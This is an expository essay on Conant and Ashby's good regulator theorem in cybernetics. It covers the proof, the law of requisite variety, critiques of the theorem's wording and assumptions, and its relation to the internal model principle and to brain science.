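# The good regulator theorem of Conant and Ashby: what it proves, how it was received, and whether it is trivial

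## Regulation, entropy and the law of requisite variety

The good regulator theorem is a result in cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. It concerns what a regulator, anything that holds a system steady against disturbance, must be like to do its job as well as possible. The theorem is the work of Roger Conant, an information engineer at the University of Illinois in Chicago, and W. Ross Ashby (1903–1972), an English psychiatrist whose books helped found cybernetics. In 1948 Ashby built the homeostat, a machine that returned to equilibrium after a disturbance, and from 1960 he taught at the University of Illinois at Urbana.

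Engineers had long built models of the things they wanted to control because it was convenient, though they had other methods. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, Conant and Ashby (1970) set out to prove that a model is necessary. They wrote that any regulator that is both as successful and as simple as possible must be isomorphic with the system it regulates, which in ordinary mathematical usage means matching it in structure, element for element. As a corollary, they concluded that the brain, so far as it succeeds as an efficient regulator for survival, must learn by forming models of its environment.

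Critics object that "model" in the proof means only that the regulator's action is a fixed function of the system's state, which is much less than the title implies. The dispute is over whether this weak sense of "model" can support the conclusions that Conant, Ashby and many later writers have drawn from the proof.

### Three tests of success

Conant and Ashby explain the parts of a regulated situation with the example of a hunter shooting at a flying pheasant. The regulator, R, consists of the variables in the hunter's brain. The system, S, is everything else that bears on the shot, such as the motion of the bird and the gun. Primary disturbances, such as changes in the bird's angle of approach, the hunter's posture, the wind and the light, affect both R and S. Z is the set of all possible outcomes, and the goal set, G, is the subset of Z in which the shot hits the bird. The hunter is a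 good regulator if, whatever the disturbance, R and S combine to give an outcome in G. The scheme does not require the variables to be numbers or the effects to be smooth or linear.

For their proof, Conant and Ashby leave out the separate disturbances and let S itself vary. Each state of S occurs with probability p(S), and a regulator is a list of probabilities, p(R|S), giving the chance of each action in each state. State and action together determine the outcome, Z = ψ(R,S), where ψ is a table listing the result of each action in each state. Here S is whatever R has to contend with, and Conant and Ashby call it both R's "opponent" and the "reguland".

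To grade regulators they needed a measure of how much the outcome varies, and they took it from Claude Shannon's theory of communication. The entropy of the outcome is

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z),

with the sum running over all the possible outcomes z and the result in bits. A hunter who hits half the time produces two equally likely results, hit and miss, and the entropy is 1 bit. At three hits in four it is about 0.81 bits, at nine in ten about 0.47, and a hunter who never misses brings it to zero. Four equally likely outcomes give 2 bits and eight give 3.

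Conant and Ashby consider three tests of successful regulation. A hunter's test is whether the outcome falls in the goal set every time. Where the outcome is a quantity on a scale, such as a temperature, an engineer may instead ask for a small root-mean-square error (the square root of the average squared deviation from the target). Conant and Ashby adopt the third test, low entropy of the outcome, and define successful regulation as making this entropy, H(Z), as small as possible. They choose it because entropy also applies where an observer can classify outcomes but not measure them, as with the species of fish in a trawler's catch or the amino-acid chain that a ribosome produces.

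Low entropy and small error usually go together, though Conant and Ashby grant that a mathematician can construct exceptions. Suppose one water bath strays from its set temperature by −0.2, −0.1, 0.1 or 0.2 degrees, equally often, while another is ten degrees too hot half the time and ten too cold the other half. The first has an entropy of 2 bits and the second only 1, so by the entropy test the second bath is better regulated. The entropy test conflicts even more with the goal-set test. If the only outcomes are hit and miss, a hunter who misses every shot has an entropy of zero and ranks above one who hits nine times in ten.

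In *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, Ashby (1956) had treated "keep the outcome constant at a" as the general form of any target, because moving targets can be redescribed to fit it. For example, a searchlight following an aircraft swings through a wide range of angles, but the angle between the beam and the aircraft stays at zero. Constancy alone doesn't distinguish a steady hit from a steady miss, so someone must also specify the target.

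### Sensing the cause and sensing the error

Regulators also differ in where they get their information. A cause-controlled regulator senses the disturbance itself and can act before it does any harm, whereas an error-controlled regulator senses only the resulting error and so can act only after an error has occurred.

A cow regulates its temperature both by correcting errors and by reacting to their causes. A centre in its brain responds to a fall in blood temperature by making the muscles and liver generate more heat. This is error control, because the blood has to cool first. But Conant and Ashby report that if an experimenter puts a sensitive temperature recorder in the cow's brain and drives a stream of ice-cold air past the animal, the temperature there rises without falling first. The skin has sensed the cold air, and the nervous system has reacted before the error could occur. On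 their account, the error-controlled reflex is only a reserve.

Ashby had already given a plain argument for why error control can't be perfect. When someone lowers a cold flask into a water bath, the thermostat can react only once the temperature begins to drop. All its information about the disturbance therefore comes through the variable it is meant to hold constant. *An Introduction to Cybernetics* explains that the better the thermostat controls the temperature, the more it blocks this information, and that if it held the temperature perfectly constant, the information would stop. Thermostats work in practice because errors vary in size, and the small ones carry information that lets the regulator prevent large ones.

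Conant generalised this in *The Information Transfer Required in Regulatory Processes* (1969). As he and Ashby summarised it a year later, regulators fall into two classes according to whether information flowing from the disturbance to the outcome is conserved or lost. Error control conserves it, so the disturbance's variation is still present in the outcome, in coded form, and the outcome's entropy can't fall to zero. Cause control can lose the information, and so in principle it can be perfect. Conant described error-controlled regulators as coding devices that exploit constraints in the sequence of disturbances. For example, a draught that has begun to cool the bath will probably go on cooling it for a while, so a late reaction can still help. The result was at least a year old when he published it, since the index to Ashby's journal, on ashby.info's *Error* page, lists "Conant's theorem"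 under 1968.

Conant and Ashby then called error control "a primitive and demonstrably inferior method of regulation", and said they would consider cause-controlled regulation from there on, though much of the argument would hold for both. This is a harsh judgment, since thermostats and most engineering feedback systems use error control. It is also a change of emphasis for Ashby, who in 1956 had called error control the most important form and devoted the rest of his book to it.

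### The law of requisite variety

A regulator that senses every disturbance in time can still fail if it has too few different responses. Ashby's law of requisite variety, from his 1956 book, quantifies this shortfall. By "variety" Ashby means the number of distinguishable states a thing can take, or the logarithm of that number.

Ashby introduced the law as a game between two players, S (the source of disturbance, which he labelled D) and R. S picks a row of a table, R sees the choice and picks a column, and the cell where the row and column meet is the outcome.

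| | R plays α | R plays β | R plays γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| S plays 1 | b | a | c |
| S plays 2 | a | c | b |
| S plays 3 | c | b | a |

R can force outcome a every time by answering 1 with β, 2 with α and 3 with γ. Without γ, R can still force a against 1 and 2, but against 3 the outcome must be b or c.

The law assumes that no column contains the same outcome twice, meaning that under any one action, different states of S yield different outcomes. If R has c actions, any given outcome can therefore result from at most c states of S. So if S has r states, R can't reduce the number of different outcomes below r/c. Measured logarithmically, the variety of the outcome is at least the variety of S minus the variety of R. Ashby summarized this as "only variety can destroy variety".

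Where the condition fails, R may need to do less, or nothing. A tortoise's shell reduces many kinds of blows and bites to nearly the same negligible effect while the tortoise sits still. Ashby allowed for such cases by letting each outcome appear k times in a column, which lowers the minimum variety of outcomes by log k. *The Law of Requisite Variety*, a short exposition on the Principia Cybernetica website, treats the same reduction as a buffering term and subtracts it along with the variety of R.

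Ashby thought the elementary form of the law was so obvious that it was hardly worth stating. For example, a press photographer with twenty subjects that differ in distance and lighting needs a camera with at least twenty settings. He also insisted that the law does not depend on experiment, since it is a fact about how one can arrange entries in a rectangular table. He thought it was useful for large systems, where the answer is not obvious. In one of his exercises, a general faces ten enemy divisions, each able to manoeuvre with a variety of a million bits a day. The general's intelligence comes through ten signallers, who each send 60 letters a minute for eight hours a day, at 2 bits a letter. The general therefore receives 576,000 bits a day against the enemy's ten million, and cannot achieve complete regulation, however able he is. The statistician Cosma Shalizi, in his notebook page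 *W. Ross Ashby, 1903–1972*, similarly calls the law "a very simple theorem of information theory" with profound consequences.

Counting states treats a rare disturbance and a common one alike. Ashby therefore gave a second version in terms of entropy, which takes probabilities into account. In the notation of the 1970 paper one can write it as a single chain:

H(Z) ≥ H(Z|R) = H(S|R) ≥ H(S) − H(R).

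H(Z|R) is the average uncertainty about the outcome that remains once we know R's action. Extra knowledge can't increase uncertainty on average, which gives the first inequality.

The equality in the middle follows from the condition on the table. Once the action is fixed, each state of S leads to a different outcome, so the state and the outcome determine each other and are equally uncertain.

The last step uses the joint entropy of state and action, H(S,R). It equals H(R) + H(S|R), the uncertainty about the action plus the uncertainty about the state that remains once the action is known. It is also at least H(S), since a pair can't be less uncertain than one of its members. So H(R) + H(S|R) ≥ H(S), and subtracting H(R) from both sides gives H(S|R) ≥ H(S) − H(R).

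The two sides of that last inequality are equal only when the state of S completely determines R's action. If R varies independently of S, for instance through coin tosses, the extra variation increases H(R) but does not steady the outcome. Only the part of R's variation that carries information about S helps, namely H(S) − H(S|R). This quantity is the "transinformation" that Conant linked to regulation in 1969.

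If a system has eight equally likely states, H(S) is 3 bits, and if its regulator has two possible responses, H(R) is at most 1 bit. By the law, the outcome's entropy must then be at least 2 bits, which requires at least four different outcomes. Whether a regulator can reach that minimum depends on the table. Suppose the response "leave" gives an outcome with the same number as the state, while "swap" exchanges 1 with 2, 3 with 4, and so on. Each response on its own gives a different outcome for each of the eight states, as the condition requires.

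| State of S | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome under "leave" | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| Outcome under "swap" | 2 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 6 | 5 | 8 | 7 |
| Regulator that swaps on even numbers | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| Regulator that swaps on 5 to 8 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 5 | 8 | 7 |

The regulator that swaps on even numbers does as well as the law permits. Its outcomes are 1, 3, 5 and 7, each with probability one quarter, so their entropy is 2 bits. The regulator in the bottom row also uses each response half the time, so it has the same variety of 1 bit, and its action depends just as strictly on the state of S. But all eight outcomes still occur, and the entropy stays at 3 bits, as if the regulator had done nothing. The law of requisite variety bounds how much a regulator must vary but does not specify how its actions must relate to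 the states of the system, which is the subject of the 1970 theorem.

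## What Conant and Ashby proved

According to the 1970 theorem, "the simplest optimal regulator R of a reguland S" produces events that "are related to the events S by a mapping" h from S to R. An optimal regulator is one that minimises H(Z), and a mapping assigns exactly one action to each state. A regulator can therefore make the outcome as steady as possible by always responding to the same state with the same action. An optimal regulator that does anything else contains unnecessary randomness. Conant and Ashby also say, less formally, that the regulator's actions are "merely the system's actions as seen through a mapping".

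This statement is hard to find in the paper, even for mathematicians. John Baez, a mathematician who got stuck on the paper in 2016, complained that it uses basic notation in nonstandard ways and doesn't clearly state the theorem's hypotheses or conclusion. He offered his own guess at the core of the theorem. A reader quotes him in the discussion under John Wentworth's *Fixing the Good Regulator Theorem* (2021), an article on the forum LessWrong.

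Conant and Ashby state their hypotheses only in the course of the proof. The proof does not use much of what comes before it, including the separate disturbances and the goal set of the pheasant example. It needs only the table ψ and fixed probabilities p(S), and the regulator may be any conditional distribution p(R|S).

Allowing any p(R|S) assumes that the regulator has perfect information about the state, as Wentworth points out. Alfred Harwood (2025), in *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem*, gives the example of a system whose state is a string of ten bits and a regulator that sees only the first five. This regulator can't respond differently to strings that differ only in their last five bits, so the 1970 theorem doesn't cover it. Harwood proves a version that covers such cases, in which the regulator's action is a function of what it observes.

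### The proof

The proof has two steps, a lemma and a tie-break. By the lemma, all the actions an optimal regulator uses in a given state of the system lead to the same outcome.

Suppose this were false. Then in some state s the regulator sometimes takes an action that leads to outcome a, and sometimes another action that leads to a different outcome b. Suppose too that a is at least as probable as b overall, counting every state. Now let the regulator take the first action slightly more often in s and the second slightly less. A small amount of probability, δ, moves from b to a, and every other outcome keeps the probability it had. The entropy changes at the rate

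dH/dδ = log₂ [(p(b) − δ) / (p(a) + δ)].

For any δ above zero the fraction is less than one, so its logarithm is negative and the entropy falls. The regulator was therefore not optimal, which contradicts the assumption.

The argument relies on the strict concavity of entropy. If one plots H(Z) against the amount of probability shifted between a and b, the curve bends downward everywhere, so its lowest point must lie at one end of the range, where the regulator no longer uses one of the two actions. The argument also requires s to have a positive probability, because what a regulator does in a state that never occurs has no effect on the entropy.

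The lemma still allows an optimal regulator to choose at random between actions in the same state, provided that they give the same outcome. The tie-break removes this randomness by fixing one of those actions for each such state. The outcomes don't change, so neither does H(Z), and the regulator is still optimal. Each action now has probability zero or one in a given state, so the regulator is a mapping from states to actions.

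Conant and Ashby assume that all optimal regulators produce the same distribution of outcomes, p(Z), because other cases "would merely complicate this proof". This assumption is often false. If a hunter can hit every time or miss every time, both policies have zero entropy but produce opposite outcomes. Harwood notes that the assumption is unnecessary. The lemma involves improving a single regulator, not comparing two optimal ones.

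Harwood's own proof is a little more general, because it also works when chance affects the outcome after the regulator has acted, a case the 1970 proof excludes. If a regulator tosses a coin to choose between two actions, the distribution of outcomes is a mixture of the distributions it would get by always taking one action or always taking the other. The entropy of a mixture is at least the weighted average of the entropies of its parts, and is strictly greater if the parts differ. So always taking one of the two actions does at least as well as tossing the coin, and does better unless both actions give the same distribution of outcomes.

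### An example with three states

Suppose a system has three equally likely states and its regulator has three actions, with these outcomes:

| | State s1 | State s2 | State s3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action r1 | z1 | z2 | z3 |
| Action r2 | z3 | z1 | z4 |
| Action r3 | z2 | z1 | z1 |

A regulator that tosses a coin between r1 and r2 in state s1, and uses r2 in s2 and r3 in s3, gets z1 five times in six and z3 once in six, for an entropy of 0.65 bits. By the lemma, this can't be optimal, because the two actions in s1 lead to different outcomes. If the regulator always uses r1 in s1, the outcome is always z1 and the entropy is zero. If it always uses r2 there, z3 occurs one time in three and the entropy rises to 0.92 bits. So replacing the coin toss with a fixed action lowers the entropy only if the regulator picks the right action.

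The right action in one state depends on which outcomes are possible in the others. In s1, each of the three actions produces a perfectly predictable outcome, so s1 alone gives no reason to prefer r1. The regulator should choose r1 because it produces z1, which the regulator can also get in s2 and s3.

For the same reason, the best mapping can depend on how common the states are. Suppose that in another system, the first state always leads to outcome a, the second always leads to b, and in the third the regulator can bring about either. It should choose a if the first state is more common than the second, and b if it is less common. Conant and Ashby write that if p(S) drifts slowly, the theorem holds over any period in which p(S) is nearly constant, and the mapping has to change as the probabilities do.

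In state s2 of the table, r2 and r3 both give z1, so there are two optimal mappings. One assigns r1, r2 and r3 to the three states. It is one-to-one, so anyone who sees the action can tell what the state was. The other assigns r1, r3 and r3, so an observer who sees r3 can't tell whether s2 or s3 occurred. The theorem doesn't distinguish between the two mappings. It also doesn't provide a way to find them, but it narrows the search. Conant and Ashby point out that a designer need only look among the mappings, of which this table has 27, rather than among the infinitely many ways to assign probabilities to the actions.

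### "Every", "simplest" and "good"

The title refers to every good regulator, but Conant and Ashby concede in the paper that "not all optimal regulators are models of their regulands" and say that the exceptions are "all unnecessarily complex". One exception is a regulator that tosses a coin between r2 and r3 in state s2. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, conclude that Conant and Ashby's paper doesn't strictly establish what its title claims, even on its own terms.

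The title can fairly be defended against the exceptions among optimal regulators, because anyone can replace a coin-tossing optimal regulator with a mapping and lose nothing. But most regulators that people would call good are not exactly optimal, and the theorem doesn't apply to them. If the regulator in the example uses r1 in s1 ninety-nine times in a hundred and r2 the other time, the entropy is only about 0.03 bits. This is very good regulation by any practical standard, yet the regulator is not a mapping.

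"Simplest", which appears in the theorem but not in the title, also has a narrow meaning: the proof uses it only in the sense of "without randomness". *Thoughts on the Good Regulator Theorem*, a critique posted on LessWrong after Wentworth's, suggests that the definition probably makes no sense, but it does if "simplest" is read this way. Simplicity in this sense has little to do with being simple to build. The mapping that merges s2 and s3 only has to tell s1 apart from the rest, so it would usually be easier to build than the one-to-one mapping, yet both count as equally simple. Even a mapping that lists a million unrelated responses counts as simple. A worn switch that wobbles between two equivalent settings counts as needlessly complex, even if steadying it would take an extra part.

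Contrary to the same critique, the result does not hold for every optimal regulator, so the restriction to simple ones is necessary. The coin toss in s2 is optimal, but the state does not determine how the coin lands. Without the tie-break, the lemma shows only that the outcome is a function of the state.

The most common complaint is about the word "good", because the entropy test can reward an outcome that nobody wants. Daniel Scholten, who wrote a primer on the theorem, gives the example of a thermostat that reliably holds a room at 350°F. A reader of Wentworth's article imagines a town whose streets tend to fill with garbage. A regulator that does nothing gets full streets every time, so its outcome is certain and it counts as better than one that tries to keep the streets clear but sometimes fails.

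One reply is that narrowing the outcomes is the hard part of regulation. Harwood points out that a thermostat could average 25°C by letting the temperature vary evenly between −25°C and 75°C, and that a better one keeps it in a narrow band around 25°C. On this view, low entropy is often necessary for reaching a goal, though never sufficient. A commenter answers that a bad thermostat can hold an equally narrow band around 40°C, and that reaching the goal is what matters. I think the commenter is right about the word "good", but the objection weakens the theorem less than it seems to, because the goal can be put back in two ways.

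Wentworth changes what counts as an outcome. Suppose that whenever the hunter misses, someone tosses ten coins and records the results as part of the outcome. A hunter who always misses now has an entropy of 10 bits. One who hits nine times in ten has 1.47 bits: 0.47 from hitting or missing, and 1 from the coins, which are tossed only one time in ten. The more accurate hunter therefore now counts as the better regulator. With enough coins, low entropy can match almost any preference. The 1970 proof fails for this construction, as Wentworth admits, because state and action no longer determine the outcome once it includes coin tosses, but Harwood's version allows for this kind of chance.

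The other way is to drop entropy. *Thoughts on the Good Regulator Theorem* starts from a set of acceptable actions for each state, such as those that put the outcome in the goal set. If every state has at least one acceptable action, a regulator can pick one for each state and always use it, which gives a mapping from states to actions. The lemma is no longer true, since two acceptable actions may lead to different good outcomes, but the tie-break works as before. The conclusion still holds under this different meaning of "good" because it requires so little of the regulator, only one fixed action for each state. This is also why critics doubt that a mapping deserves to be called a model.

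### The thermostat problem

In the proof, cause and effect run one way: S affects the regulator R, and both affect the outcome Z. Richard Kennaway, a persistent critic of the theorem in online discussions, objects that ordinary control systems don't work this way. A room thermostat is error-controlled, meaning that it senses the outcome, which is the temperature, and not the weather or the open window. The temperature and the thermostat affect each other, so cause and effect run in a loop. Kennaway concludes that the theorem misses every control system that senses the variable it controls. In the discussion under Harwood's article, someone asks for a practical example that the theorem does cover and is told that it is a toy model. Harwood is interested in what optimal behaviour looks like in general, and is sure that the theorem is useless for most practical control.

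Conant and Ashby thought their theorem did cover feedback, and they remark that it applies "equally well" to their diagram of error control. But as they describe that diagram, information about the disturbance reaches the regulator "after a coding through S". Their regulator therefore reads S, while Kennaway's thermostat reads Z. This addresses Kennaway's point only if the room temperature can count as part of S.

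Some of Kennaway's opponents propose to make it count by unrolling the loop in time. S is the condition of the room at the start of a minute, including its temperature. R is the heater's setting during that minute, and Z is the temperature at the end, which becomes part of S for the next minute. The rule "heat if the room is below 20°C" is now a mapping from S to R, and no arrow runs backwards. Kennaway replies that a thermostat has no time step. He adds that the unrolled diagram goes on forever, so anyone reasoning about it must use the fact that it repeats, which brings back the loop. His opponents answer that the steps can be as short as one likes, and that heat takes time to reach the sensor in any case.

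Unrolling lets the theorem apply to the thermostat, but the theorem then shows little about it. The thermostat still measures only one part of S, the current temperature, so the assumption of perfect information fails and Harwood's version is needed. The theorem's criterion for a good regulator also covers only a single step, whereas heat added now changes the situation the thermostat will face later. Harwood suggests thinking of a process that starts afresh at each step with no memory of earlier outcomes, but a heated room doesn't work that way. Wentworth, who is otherwise keen to repair the theorem, says that its content is trivial in feedback control.

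Virgo and colleagues avoid the problem by using a new definition that includes time. An agent and its environment affect each other at every step, and an observer specifies a "good set" of their joint states. The agent is a good regulator if, from some starting point, the two stay inside the good set forever. A thermostat that keeps a room between 19°C and 25°C satisfies this definition without sensing the weather. The definition handles both feedback and goals, but the theorem that Virgo and colleagues prove from it is new and uses a different notion of model.

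### When the action reveals the state

The abstract of the 1970 paper says that the regulator is isomorphic with its system, but the theorem establishes only a mapping, which may merge states. *Thoughts on the Good Regulator Theorem* attributes this difference to the paper's own equation for isomorphism, which requires only that one function be computable from another. By that definition, a constant is isomorphic to everything. But under one further condition, the mapping must be one-to-one. Conant and Ashby don't draw this conclusion, but it follows from their theorem and the law of requisite variety.

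The condition, which the law also assumes, is that different states lead to different outcomes under any single action. By the derivation of the law, H(S|R) is then never greater than H(Z). If regulation is perfect, H(Z) is zero, so H(S|R) must also be zero, which means the state can be inferred from the action. By the theorem, the state also determines the action in the simplest optimal regulator, so the mapping h is one-to-one.

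The table above fails the condition, because r3 gives z1 in both s2 and s3. That is why a regulator could merge those two states and still be perfect. Change the outcomes of r3 from z2, z1, z1 to z2, z4, z1:

| | State s1 | State s2 | State s3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action r1 | z1 | z2 | z3 |
| Action r2 | z3 | z1 | z4 |
| Action r3 | z2 | z4 | z1 |

No row now contains the same outcome twice. The only way to get the same outcome every time is to answer s1 with r1, s2 with r2 and s3 with r3, which always gives z1.

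This combined result requires at least as many actions as there are states, but the inequality behind it also covers imperfect regulators. If, under the same condition, a regulator holds the outcome's entropy to 0.1 bits, its actions leave at most 0.1 bits of uncertainty about the state, whether or not the regulator is optimal or deterministic. In the second table, the regulator that tosses a coin between r1 and r2 in s1 has an outcome entropy of 0.65 bits, and its actions leave 0.46 bits of uncertainty about the state. In the first table, where the condition fails, the regulator that merges s2 and s3 has an outcome entropy of zero, but its actions leave 0.67 bits of uncertainty about the state.

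## How the theorem was taken up in cybernetics, control engineering and brain science

Conant and Ashby thought their theorem would matter to designers and to people who study the brain. They imagined a designer who wants to regulate the traffic around an airport and starts by modelling the flows, but has a "nagging fear" that someone will judge the work useless. The theorem, they wrote, changes model-making "from optional to compulsory", so this designer can stop worrying, and one who hasn't started yet knows to build a model first.

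The proof gives the designer less than that. An airport model is a simulation that someone builds and studies before the regulator exists, whereas the theorem concerns the finished regulator, which can perform optimally by always giving the same response to the same traffic. A designer could arrive at such a regulator by trial and error without ever simulating an airport. Conant and Ashby allow for this, adding that the model may have "simply developed as the regulator was improved". But then any way of reaching an optimal regulator counts as making a model, and the theorem gives the designer no reason to build one first.

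Conant and Ashby were bolder about the brain, claiming to have proved that it must model its environment. They thought that others had often suggested this, but only as a possibility. They claimed to have founded a "theoretical neurology", and compared it with what hydraulics had done for the study of the heart. Two centuries earlier, people had assumed that whatever the heart did was right, but engineers now know what a pump ought to do and can measure how well a heart does it. Conant and Ashby expected scientists to measure how efficiently the brain models its environment in the same way.

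Conant and Ashby add in their abstract that the brain must form these models as it learns, but their proof does not cover learning. It only compares finished regulators, so an animal born with the right fixed reflex for every situation would satisfy the theorem.

### Cybernetics and systems science

A reader of Wentworth's *Fixing the Good Regulator Theorem* found that the 1970 paper had been cited 1,317 times, and the count has since passed 1,700. The reader suspects that many people saw the confident title and the citation count and assumed that someone else had checked the proof. Systems scientists treated the paper as a classic, reprinting it under its original title in the 1991 collection *Facets of Systems Science*.

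Principia Cybernetica Web's *Law of Regulatory Models* reproduces an entry from the cybernetician Klaus Krippendorff's dictionary. Krippendorff calls the theorem a stronger version of the law of requisite variety. He says a regulator needs enough variety and must also "be or have a homomorphic" representation of the system, meaning one that preserves structure but may merge distinct states. "Homomorphic" is closer to the proof than the "isomorphic" of the 1970 abstract. But Krippendorff applies the result to any regulator that can confine the system's fluctuations, while the proof covers only optimal ones. The entry also inserts "contain" after "be" in the paper's title, although the proof doesn't require any part of the regulator to represent the system.

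The theorem is also not a logically stronger version of the law of requisite variety. A tortoise that stays still under every blow follows a constant mapping from states to actions. If its shell makes all the blows equally harmless, it is an optimal regulator with no variety in its actions.

*Beer's ideas*, a chapter on the work of the management theorist Stafford Beer (1926–2002), quotes his slogan, "If cybernetics is the science of control, management is the profession of control." The slogan doesn't depend on the 1970 theorem. A manager who accepts the slogan can use the law of requisite variety to ask whether an organisation has enough different responses to its problems, without taking a view on whether regulators are models.

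Mick Ashby's *Ethical Regulators and Super-Ethical Systems* (2020) builds much more on the 1970 theorem. He lists nine requisites for a regulator to be both effective and ethical. The six for effectiveness are purpose, truth, variety, predictability, intelligence and influence over the system. An ethical regulator also needs ethics (in the form of ranked rules), integrity and transparency. He equates variety with the law of requisite variety and predictability with the good regulator theorem.

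Mick Ashby uses "predictability" to mean having models of the system, and of the regulator itself, that are accurate enough to rank possible actions by their results. The 1970 proof involves no such ranking and no model of the regulator. An optimal regulator can be a list of responses, one for each state, that someone else worked out. He therefore relies on the 1970 paper's title, which he presents as the proved result. In his own informal proof that the nine requisites are necessary, he invites readers to cover each one in a diagram with a thumb and ask whether the system could still work. To show that the nine are sufficient, he reports that he knows of no counterexample and offers to add a tenth if someone finds one. *Ethical Systems & Ethical Cybernetics*, a page on ashby.info, makes the 1970 title one of the first premises of a "model-centric" cybernetics.

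The physicist James Crutchfield wrote *Requisite Complexity*, a commentary on the paper, for the Santa Fe Institute collection *Foundational Papers in Complexity Science*. He revisits the paper in light of later work on nonlinear dynamics and information theory, and sees today's complex-systems research as a revival of Norbert Wiener's cybernetics. His view of the paper's place in history doesn't depend on how much its proof establishes.

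Daniel Scholten wrote a 44-page primer on the proof, at roughly high-school level. The first 15 pages explain mappings and conditional probability, and later he uses calculus to prove the property of entropy on which the lemma depends. Scholten wondered why the theorem wasn't famous. One admirer on Stack Exchange, whom the same reader of Wentworth's article quotes, ranked its importance for control theory with that of Einstein's work for physics. The admirer was asking whether anyone had a rigorous proof, and nobody had answered.

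In a 2010 paper Scholten extended the idea to keys and locks. The theorem treats states and actions as bare labels, so it doesn't cover the match between a key's cuts and a lock's pins that makes the comparison attractive. Applied to a caretaker with a bunch of keys, it proves only that the caretaker can always use the same key for the same door. A caretaker with a master key can use it for every door and still be an optimal regulator.

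### The internal model principle

Casti (1985), in *Canonical Models and the Law of Requisite Variety*, wrote that control engineers found something "annoyingly elusive" about Ashby's law of requisite variety. The law is plainly about regulation, their daily work, but it does not distinguish between kinds of regulator or system, and it is hard to fit into the differential equations they normally start from.

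Bruce Francis and W. M. Wonham began from that starting point. In 1976 they credited Conant and Ashby with "plausibility arguments" and proved their own result, the internal model principle, from exact assumptions. The principle gives a definite meaning to the claim that a controller contains a model, and its simplest example is a widely used controller.

Let x be the amount by which a room is too warm, u the heater's output relative to its normal level, and d a constant disturbance, such as a steady draught. With a prime for rate of change, suppose that

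x′ = −x + u + d and u′ = −kx, where k > 0.

The first equation describes the room, which drifts back towards its target unless the heater or the draught pushes it away. The second describes an integral controller, which senses only the error x and keeps raising the heat while the room is too cold and lowering it while the room is too warm.

Both rates of change are zero only when x = 0 and u = −d. For positive k, the room always approaches this point, because the roots of λ² + λ + k = 0 determine how fast departures from it shrink, and both roots have negative real parts. If a draught alone would leave the room 3 degrees too cold, d is −3, and the heater's output settles at 3 with no error left.

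A controller that reacts only in proportion to the current error, u = −kx, can't do this. The error settles at d/(1 + k), so with k = 9 the same draught leaves the room 0.3 degrees too cold. A larger k reduces the error but never removes it.

The integral controller contains a model of the draught in two respects. Once the error is zero, the controller receives no further signal and its value stays constant, as the draught's does. The controller also settles at a different value u for each strength of draught d, so anyone who knows u can work out d.

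Wonham (2018), in *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory*, states these two criteria for systems in general, using only sets and functions. He makes four assumptions:

- From any starting point, the whole system settles into a pattern of behaviour that the outside world drives.
- Within that pattern the error is zero.
- Signals from outside affect the controller only when there is an error.
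- Any difference between two states of the outside world eventually makes a difference to the controller.

The third assumption yields the first criterion almost directly: while the error is zero, the controller's next state depends only on its present one. The second criterion, that different states of the outside world go with different states of the controller, follows by contradiction. If two states of the world went with the same controller state, the controller would behave identically in both cases from then on, which the fourth assumption rules out. The match also persists, since at each step the controller's own rule takes it to the state that corresponds to the world's next state.

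The match in dynamics determines which disturbances a controller can cancel. If the draught grows steadily stronger, with d changing at a constant rate a, the integral controller lags behind and the error settles at a/k. This controller's output stays constant when the error is zero, so it can't reproduce a steady change without an error. With a second integrator, suitably tuned, it can reproduce both a level and a rate of change, and the error goes to zero again.

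This complicates Conant and Ashby's low opinion of error control. They objected that information about the disturbance has to pass through the outcome. It does so here, since the error added up over time comes to exactly d/k if u starts at zero. But a constant draught brings no new variation after that, so the error can fall to zero and stay there. Error control must remain imperfect only when the disturbance keeps changing in ways that the controller can't reproduce.

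Conant and Ashby's proof also leaves out a weakness of cause control, which they preferred. Suppose a regulator measures the draught directly and sets u = −d, but the heater delivers only 95 per cent of its intended output. An error of 0.05d then remains, and the regulator cannot detect it. The integral controller raises its setting until the error is gone. Wonham's second result generalises this. If regulation stays perfect while the properties of the system vary over a rich enough range, the controller must use error feedback and contain an internal model.

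The principle is still narrower than the claim in the 1970 title. The integral controller models the draught but not the room, and it works unchanged in a room that loses heat five times as fast. Wonham writes that the principle captures only a primitive sort of intelligence and leaves learning and adaptation as open questions. He introduces it with the psychologist Kenneth Craik's 1943 proposal that the nervous system models external events, and he doesn't cite Conant and Ashby.

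The 1970 theorem applies to the same heater if d is the system's state, u the action and the final temperature the outcome. It then gives a mapping from draughts to heater settings, which is one-to-one if regulation is perfect. The internal model principle adds an account of how the controller's state changes over time, which the theorem does not cover.

Neither result seems to be common knowledge among engineers. *Some Remarks on Regulator Theorems No One Asked For*, written by a student at the university where Conant and Ashby had worked, reports that a friend and a teacher in electrical engineering did not recognise the internal model principle. The student admits that this is a skewed sample. But Pieter Eykhoff (1994), a control engineer at Eindhoven, used the title *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* for an article of his own. He asked whether engineers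 really need a model of the process they control and concluded that they do, drawing on what he called elementary philosophical considerations and on examples of optimal control schemes. His argument rests on the examples and does not depend on the 1970 proof.

### Brains and neural networks

Martin Seligman, Peter Railton, Roy Baumeister and Chandra Sripada cite Eykhoff's article in a 2013 psychology paper on how people and animals guide their actions by imagining possible futures. A mapping from the present state to an action involves no picture of the future, although the title seems to support their view.

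Chris Frith and Thomas Metzinger used the theorem to explain why people punish themselves. According to a commenter's summary under *Fixing the Good Regulator Theorem*, they argue that someone trying to avoid punishment is in effect trying to regulate society's behaviour, and so needs an internal model of what society wants. That model then begins to regulate the person. The commenter finds the argument plausible but doubts that it depends much on the theorem's mathematics. The doubt is reasonable, since a person could avoid punishment by following a list of rules, and the theorem gives no reason to prefer a model of other people's wishes to such a list.

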